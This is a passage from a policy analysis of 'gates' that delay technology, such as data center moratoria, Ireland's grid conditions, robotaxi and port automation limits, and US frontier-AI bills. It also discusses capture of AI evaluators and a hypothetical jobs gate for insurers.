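State legislatures have mostly refused to adopt moratoria. Lawmakers had proposed statewide moratoria in nine states by May 2026, according to Thompson and Richesin (2026), and in at least 15 by August, according to McGuireWoods. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

Governors have done more on their own authority. On July 14, New York's Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The pause can last up to a year, during which the state is supposed to write rules to protect electricity customers and the environment (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). Davis and Olson cite an estimate that the pause has delayed nearly one gigawatt.

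A much larger pause began in Texas on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect to the state's main grid, which stopped the grid operator's review of new connections. BloombergNEF calculated that this affected almost 49.8 gigawatts of projects, about a fifth of the US pipeline, Utility Dive reports. Many projects in such queues never get built, so the real loss would be smaller. On September 21, Texas also froze environmental permits, which developers need to generate their own power.

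The grid operator was aiming to file its audit by December 10. Barkin and colleagues point out that the audit won't restart permitting by itself, because the state must still decide to resume it. The audit can establish the projects' power demand, but nobody has announced in advance what level would be too high.

Oregon has also frozen air and water permits for data centers until July 2027. These state pauses are harder to avoid than local ones because a developer who can choose another county still needs the state's permits or its grid.

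### Where the projects went

Bommarito writes that developers who meet a moratorium in one place look at neighboring communities, which then adopt their own. In Georgia, Douglas County adopted the first moratorium in March 2025, and at least 24 local governments had done the same by April 2026. But he also attributes the spread to news coverage and shared planning advisers, and he doesn't count how many projects moved.

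Data center construction has continued in places without bans. Tilton (2026) reports in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that the bans are concentrated in metropolitan areas, while most new facilities are planned for rural ones. Meta has expanded its plans for a site in rural Louisiana to five gigawatts, according to ACEC's *Pausing Progress?*. Rural sites also offer cheap land and room for power plants, so developers might have chosen them even without the bans.

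Virginia and Pennsylvania don't allow local moratoria, so opponents elsewhere can push a project toward the places least able to refuse it. Instead of a moratorium, Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, began requiring special approval for new data centers in March 2025. It exempted applications it had already accepted.

### Dublin's grid

Ireland has limited data centers for longer than any US state. Data centers used about 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and many are around Dublin, where the grid is short of capacity. In November 2021, the energy regulator told the grid companies to judge each new application for a data center connection by the site's location, whether it could supply its own power, and whether it could cut demand when the system was under strain. In practice, this closed the Dublin area to new connections, and the grid operator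 indicated that the area would stay closed until about 2028.

The regulator used its existing powers over grid connections, so it did not need a new law or a finding about AI. Some developers looked outside Dublin, and others applied to connect to the gas network to generate their own electricity. This reduced pressure on the grid but did not address the concerns about climate.

In December 2025, after four years, the regulator replaced this case-by-case approach with clearer conditions. A large new data center must provide generation or storage to match its demand, on site or nearby. It must also cover at least 80% of its yearly use with renewable electricity from new Irish projects, though it has several years to arrange this. The regulator could set these conditions without deciding whether Ireland needs more data centers.

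### Robotaxis and a human operator

In 2025, after the robotaxi company Waymo began mapping Boston's streets, city councilors proposed an ordinance with two gates. The city would have to study the effects of self-driving vehicles, including on drivers' jobs, before issuing permits. Even then, a human safety operator would have to be in the vehicle. Unions representing drivers supported the ordinance. The council hadn't passed it by the end of the year.

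The study would have had the same problem as the clerical-jobs gate, because the proposal set no acceptable level of job loss. The operator requirement is easy to check, but it removes most of the reason to run a robotaxi, because a company that must pay someone to sit in the car saves nothing on drivers.

California came closer with a similar rule for heavy trucks. In 2023 and 2024, the legislature passed bills requiring a human operator, with strong support from the Teamsters union, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Meanwhile, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver.

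New York has kept driverless taxis out with a much older traffic safety law, which requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. Governor Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, which taxi drivers opposed, but withdrew the plan in February 2026 for lack of support in the legislature. The labor proposals in Boston and California hadn't kept driverless taxis out, and New York's law did so without anyone having to show how many drivers would lose their jobs.

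### Ports from Maine to Texas

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won a gate on automation by striking. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed the ports for three days in October 2024, and automation was one of the main disputes. Members ratified a new contract in February 2025 that runs until September 30, 2030.

The 2025 contract bars fully automated terminals and equipment that works without people. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and worker protections. Earlier contracts had similar clauses, so this one strengthened an existing gate.

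An employer that wants a crane needing fewer operators can offer to keep the operators in other jobs, and the union can accept or refuse without anyone having to forecast the effect on employment. S. 4214 gives companies no comparable option.

Actors won a narrower restriction in their 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, which required a performer's consent before a studio made or used a digital replica of that performer. Casino workers in Las Vegas negotiated severance pay for those who lose their jobs to technology, but this doesn't delay the technology's deployment.

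These contracts bind only the employers that sign them. A shipping line can send cargo through a more automated port on the West Coast, although the cost of moving it overland limits how much will shift. Truck drivers and the shops that pay more when ports are slower have no vote on the contracts.

### Did checkable duties work best?

| Case | Legal power | Length | What changed | Was the original question answered? |
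|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Emergency order under the GDPR | Four weeks | Notices, objection form, age check | Partly; no ruling on training |
| DeepSeek in Italy | The same | Open-ended | App left the stores | No |
| Meta's assistant in the EU | Request from the Irish regulator | Nine months | More notice, easier objection | Mostly, but case by case |
| Local data center moratoria | Land-use powers | Usually a year, often extended | Few projects delayed; some new rules | Sometimes |
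| Texas pause | Governor's orders | From August 2026 | Connections and permits on hold | Audit due in December 2026 |
| Dublin | Grid connection policy | About four years, then new conditions | Sites bring their own power | Yes, as a condition on each site |
| Boston robotaxis | Proposed ordinance | Not in force | Nothing required | No |
| East and Gulf Coast ports | Union contract | To September 2030 | Automation needs agreement | Replaced by consent |

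Privacy gates opened fastest, partly because of existing law. The GDPR already required companies to inform people and let them object, so the Garante could turn a broad worry about ChatGPT into a list of requirements that OpenAI could meet in a few weeks. Dublin's restrictions became more predictable once the regulator had specified how much power a site must provide. Boston's councilors had no comparable duty to enforce, since no American law limits how many drivers robotaxis may replace.

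But DeepSeek faced the same law and regulator as OpenAI and denied that the law applied to it. A legal duty is useful only if the company wants access to the market enough to comply, or if the state can keep the company's product out.

The ChatGPT case also counts partly against the idea. OpenAI met the conditions that were easy to check, and the Garante then gave up its strongest means of pressure while the harder question was still open. By the time a court ruled, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and the dispute was about which country's regulator should have handled it. A gate that opens once a company meets the easy conditions may leave the important question to a slow investigation.

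Local moratoria on data centers rest on well-established powers, and anyone can see whether a building is going up. But they rarely stop construction, because they apply to the wrong sites or end too soon.

The duty also does not have to exist beforehand. East Wenatchee used its pause to write one, and the dockworkers bargained for theirs. In both cases the applicant knew the condition for passing the gate and could meet it, either by showing that the utility had enough power or by reaching a deal on staffing. Having a known condition that the applicant can meet may be a better guide than having an existing law. For jobs, though, the condition that has worked is the agreement of a union strong enough to close the ports, and only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to any union.

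## Who decides that a question is answered, and who gains from delay

A union can allow a new crane into an East Coast port, a regulator allowed ChatGPT back into Italy, and only Congress could end the moratorium in S. 4214. Whoever can lift a gate can also leave it in place, so how a gate ends affects who gains from delay.

### Five ways to end a gate

Suppose a law closes the clerical-jobs gate on January 1, 2027, and nobody does anything after that.

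If the law sets an end date of January 1, 2029, the gate opens that day regardless of what anyone has learned. Developers then gain from a slow study, and they can slow it by withholding data on how customers use their systems. People who want to keep the systems out have to win an extension, as residents of DeKalb County did three times with the county's data center pause.

A law can instead open the gate when an indicator, such as unemployment among clerks, falls below a set level. This removes the need for a decision but makes the gate depend on data collection. The US government published no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a shutdown had stopped the survey, so the law needs a rule for missing data. Employers can also keep the indicator low without falsifying it. An employer that cuts every clerk from 40 hours a week to 20 halves their work but leaves unemployment unchanged,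 because part-time workers count as employed. A president can also fire the official in charge of the numbers, as President Trump did in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

When an agency has not ruled on a product, the law can let it go on sale, as the 1938 drug law did, or keep it off the market, as the 1962 law did. Delay helps industry in the first case and the product's opponents in the second, so either side can have a reason to keep the agency short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement would bind only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, could keep pace with new releases.

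If a gate opens only when the people affected vote to open it, it stays closed until somebody calls the vote. Who gets to vote matters as much as the question. An insurer that needs its clerks' approval to deploy AI could first let its 100 temporary clerks go, then promise the other 300 job security. The 300 would probably vote yes, and the 100 would have no vote. If all the clerks in the industry voted, those at rival insurers might vote no to protect their own employers' business.

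A gate that only a new law can open stays closed if legislators do nothing, which is common. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Anyone who can hold up the law can also demand something unrelated in return for letting it pass.

### The federal bills and the European Commission

The three main federal proposals of late 2026 all rely on an agency's finding. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares them with the European Union's AI Act. The risks listed for the FRONTIER Act come from its July text.

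| Rule | Who tests the models | What happens if the decider does nothing | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private evaluators | The model goes on sale | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI acting alone, loss of control |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | The model waits for approval | Dangers from advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | A model that meets the safety standards goes on sale | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security; the speed of AI progress |
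| EU AI Act | The developer, with evaluations by the European Commission | The model goes on sale | Systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole |

None of the American bills appears to let the government hold back a model over jobs, privacy or energy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures as California's SB 53 to define a catastrophic risk, but counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident. Layoffs at thousands of offices wouldn't count, because lost wages aren't property damage and the layoffs aren't a single incident.

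The same bill allows a model's risk if the expected benefits outweigh it, but doesn't define benefits. A developer could therefore argue that saving employers $20 billion a year in wages counts in a model's favor, while the clerks' lost pay couldn't count against it.

DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that an earlier draft, from June, included provisions on AI education, the workforce and the energy efficiency of data centers. In July, the sponsors introduced only the part on oversight of frontier models, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

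The SAFE AI Act might affect jobs indirectly. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve, which could delay layoffs that depend on better models. But *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," which wouldn't fit gradual job loss. Most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

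The European Commission has more room to use its power to restrict or recall models, because privacy is a fundamental right in EU law. The code of practice that companies can sign also lists privacy, the environment and economic security among the risks they should consider. Jobs might come under economic security. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which would be hard to show for clerical work that older models can also do. Developers must document how much energy a model uses, but the AI Act sets no limit.

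### Capture under the two triggers

Companies can weaken a capability gate because they know more about their models than the regulator does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) asks who would pay the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to embed in AI companies. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff earn, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate. If they earn as much as the staff, he thinks the money will come from Anthropic's own backers. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed.

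OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear defense that no private company can replicate. Government testers are therefore probably better placed to judge tests for weapons risks than tests for loss of control, where companies have most of the experience. The Institute for Security and Technology says that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of evaluators.

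The July FRONTIER Act would use licensing to try to make private evaluators independent. An evaluator would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That would give evaluators a reason to be strict, but the market for evaluators may form before any such law passes. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

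A societal gate depends less on AI companies' technical knowledge than a capability gate does, since many labor economists work for universities and governments. But the companies hold the data on how customers use their systems, and they could exploit a vague release condition by arguing that a study had already met it.

Established companies can use either gate to keep out newcomers. With a capability gate, they benefit if testing is expensive. The July FRONTIER Act limits this advantage by requiring the fullest outside assessment only of developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. With a gate on new office systems, established companies gain from every month of delay, even without expensive tests, because their older systems stay on sale. Existing hospitals gain in much the same way by objecting to new ones.

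Organized opponents have more opportunities to delay deployment under a societal gate than under a capability gate. They can hold up clerical systems by asking for another study, whereas to keep a model off the market over biological weapons they have to dispute a test result. Unions, makers of older software, outsourcing firms and towns that depend on an insurer's offices could all want to delay clerical systems, for different reasons.

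A government can still abuse a gate tied to dangerous capabilities. The office of Rep. Lieu, a sponsor of a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, calls the use of an export law against Fable 5 awkward. A statute with stated grounds would make it easier to tell a safety decision from a political one. Such grounds would help less with a gate tied to societal questions, because an official could approve a friendly company's office system, order another study of a critic's system, and cite the same uncertain evidence for both.

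### Whether Anthropic's proposals serve Anthropic

Karpf believes Amodei's concern about AI is sincere but secondary to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. He argues that Anthropic asks for regulation only when regulation would give it an advantage, for example by making rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Amodei cites the supervisors regulators place inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. In his view, companies shouldn't design their own regulation, even if their leaders mean well.

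In a September letter, a coalition of advocacy groups including Common Cause and Consumer Reports urged the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies," set binding safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter and also signed it (ARI, 2026).

Critics got better evidence in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set by SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control.

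Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes further limits in the draft bill. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's or the evaluators' views. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Evaluators could certify themselves, and companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits." The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

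Anthropic replied that the bill reflected the framework it had promoted openly since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough." Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company will revise the bill.

Going to court could also have served the public, because a judge could have demanded the evidence behind the Fable 5 order. Hashim says the draft has better security rules than the FRONTIER Act. In November, Amodei asked for more government power than the draft allowed, including power over training. That would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals, although a company near the front can lose less from a rule that slows everyone.

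The draft meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Anthropic's intent and action are on record, and the July FRONTIER Act is a benchmark for what some legislators already supported. But policy hasn't moved toward the draft. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the July bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. None of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws. So the draft shows that Anthropic tried to shape the gate in its favor, but it has not succeeded.

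Karpf's argument is also compatible with either trigger, because a government that took the decision away from companies could base it on dangerous capabilities or on societal questions.

### When a gate only moves the activity

In the earlier illustration, a one-year wait avoided an expected $20 billion in harm and cost $9 billion in benefits, for a gain of $11 billion. Suppose 60% of the activity leaks because customers switch to a foreign system. If the harm and the benefits leak equally, the gate avoids $8 billion in harm and costs $3.6 billion in benefits, so the gain falls to $4.4 billion. If attackers abroad use the foreign system against domestic hospitals while domestic companies can't use it, the gate avoids $8 billion in harm but costs the full $9 billion in benefits, for a loss of $1 billion.

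Leakage also depends on how long the gate stays closed. If the nearest foreign rival is six months behind, a two-month weapons test ends before the rival has an equivalent model. A two-year jobs study would give the rival 18 months to sell one. If export controls on chips put the rival nine months behind instead of six, those 18 months would shrink only to 15. Export controls therefore make a short gate more practical but do little for a long one. They don't help if someone has already published the weights of an equivalent model.

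A gate on one company loses its effect sooner, because its American rivals may be only weeks behind. A rule for all large developers reduces this problem but can miss models trained with methods that need less computation. The July FRONTIER Act covers models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it.

A gate on sales is harder to avoid than a gate on development. A developer can't escape the EU's rules by moving from California to Singapore, because the rules apply to any company that wants to sell in the EU. A company can refuse to sell there, as Meta did for a time with its assistant, but then it loses the market.

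International agreements would reduce the reward for going ahead while others wait. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want Washington to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Governments would need such tools to check whether others were keeping an agreement. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that international meetings have shifted from safety toward sovereignty, investment and adoption.

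An agreement on biological weapons should be easier to reach than one on jobs, because an epidemic could hurt every country that signed. Each country would have a reason to break an agreement on jobs. If it replaces its claims clerks with AI while its neighbors keep theirs, its insurers can offer lower prices and win business abroad.

### A jobs gate that officials could run

A workable jobs gate would have to be much narrower than "AI systems for office work." The hypothetical gate below covers claims processing at insurers, because insurers need a license, so regulators can enforce the rule wherever the work is done.

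| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Object | AI systems that process claims on policies sold in the country, at insurers with at least 200 claims clerks |
| Trial | A lottery picks 20 insurers that can install a system immediately; the others wait |
| Question | Over the next year, do clerks at those 20 insurers lose more than 5% of their earnings, compared with similar office workers in other industries? |
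| Indicator | The wages that employers already report to the states for unemployment insurance |
| Decider | Five labor economists with fixed terms and public funding, and no ties to insurers, AI companies or unions |
| Deadline | 18 months after the trial starts |
| Default | The gate opens if the economists miss the deadline |
| Release condition | A loss of 5% or less; otherwise, each insurer may proceed once it has funded two years of wage insurance for the clerks it lets go |
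| Appeal | Anyone affected has 30 days to challenge errors of fact or law; a court rules within 60 days, and the finding applies meanwhile |
| Penalty | An insurer that installs a system early can't sell new policies |

The comparison with other industries avoids the effect of competition between insurers, which distorted the earlier insurance trial. But other industries are adopting AI too, so the study could understate the loss. The study follows people rather than positions, so a clerk who leaves for a better-paid job doesn't count as harmed.

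Suppose average earnings changes vary between insurers with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the comparison group is large enough to add little error. With 20 insurers, the standard error is 8/√20, or about 1.8 points. If AI had no effect, the measured loss would have less than a 1% chance of crossing the 5% line. A true loss of 8% would cross it about 95% of the time, but a true loss of exactly 5% only half the time. By comparison, the unemployment trigger described earlier had about a 40% chance of a false alarm over five years.

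Eighteen months is slightly less than the longest wait justified by the supporter's assumptions in the earlier model, but far more than the longest wait justified by the opponent's. The trial reduces the losses from waiting because some insurers and their customers get the benefits immediately.

Insurers could still game the trial by postponing layoffs until the year ended. Measuring losses again a year later, and requiring retroactive payments if they had exceeded the threshold, would remove much of that incentive. A government that disliked the gate could leave the economists' seats empty so that the gate opened by default, and if the default were reversed, a government that disliked AI could do the same to keep it closed.

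In the earlier example, an insurer let 300 of its 400 clerks go. At $50,000 each, it would save $15 million a year in wages. If all 300 found jobs paying $36,000, wage insurance covering the full difference would cost $4.2 million a year for two years. The insurer would probably pay, and the clerks would lose their jobs but get temporary compensation. Amodei wrote in June that policy can help most by "buying us time," both by slowing job loss and by supporting the people affected, and this gate would do a little of each.

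Its supporters would have to give up a lot. General chatbots and most office software would stay outside the gate, and legislators would need a separate rule for each new kind of work. The study would miss young people whom insurers never hired, even though reduced hiring of young workers is the best-documented sign of harm so far. The clerks would have no vote, so anyone who believes workers have a right to refuse automation would have to accept the legislature's 5% threshold.

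Supporters would also lose their leverage over Congress. The gate would open on a known date or after a known payment, so AI companies would have no reason to lobby for the broader laws on workers, privacy and energy that S. 4214 is meant to produce.
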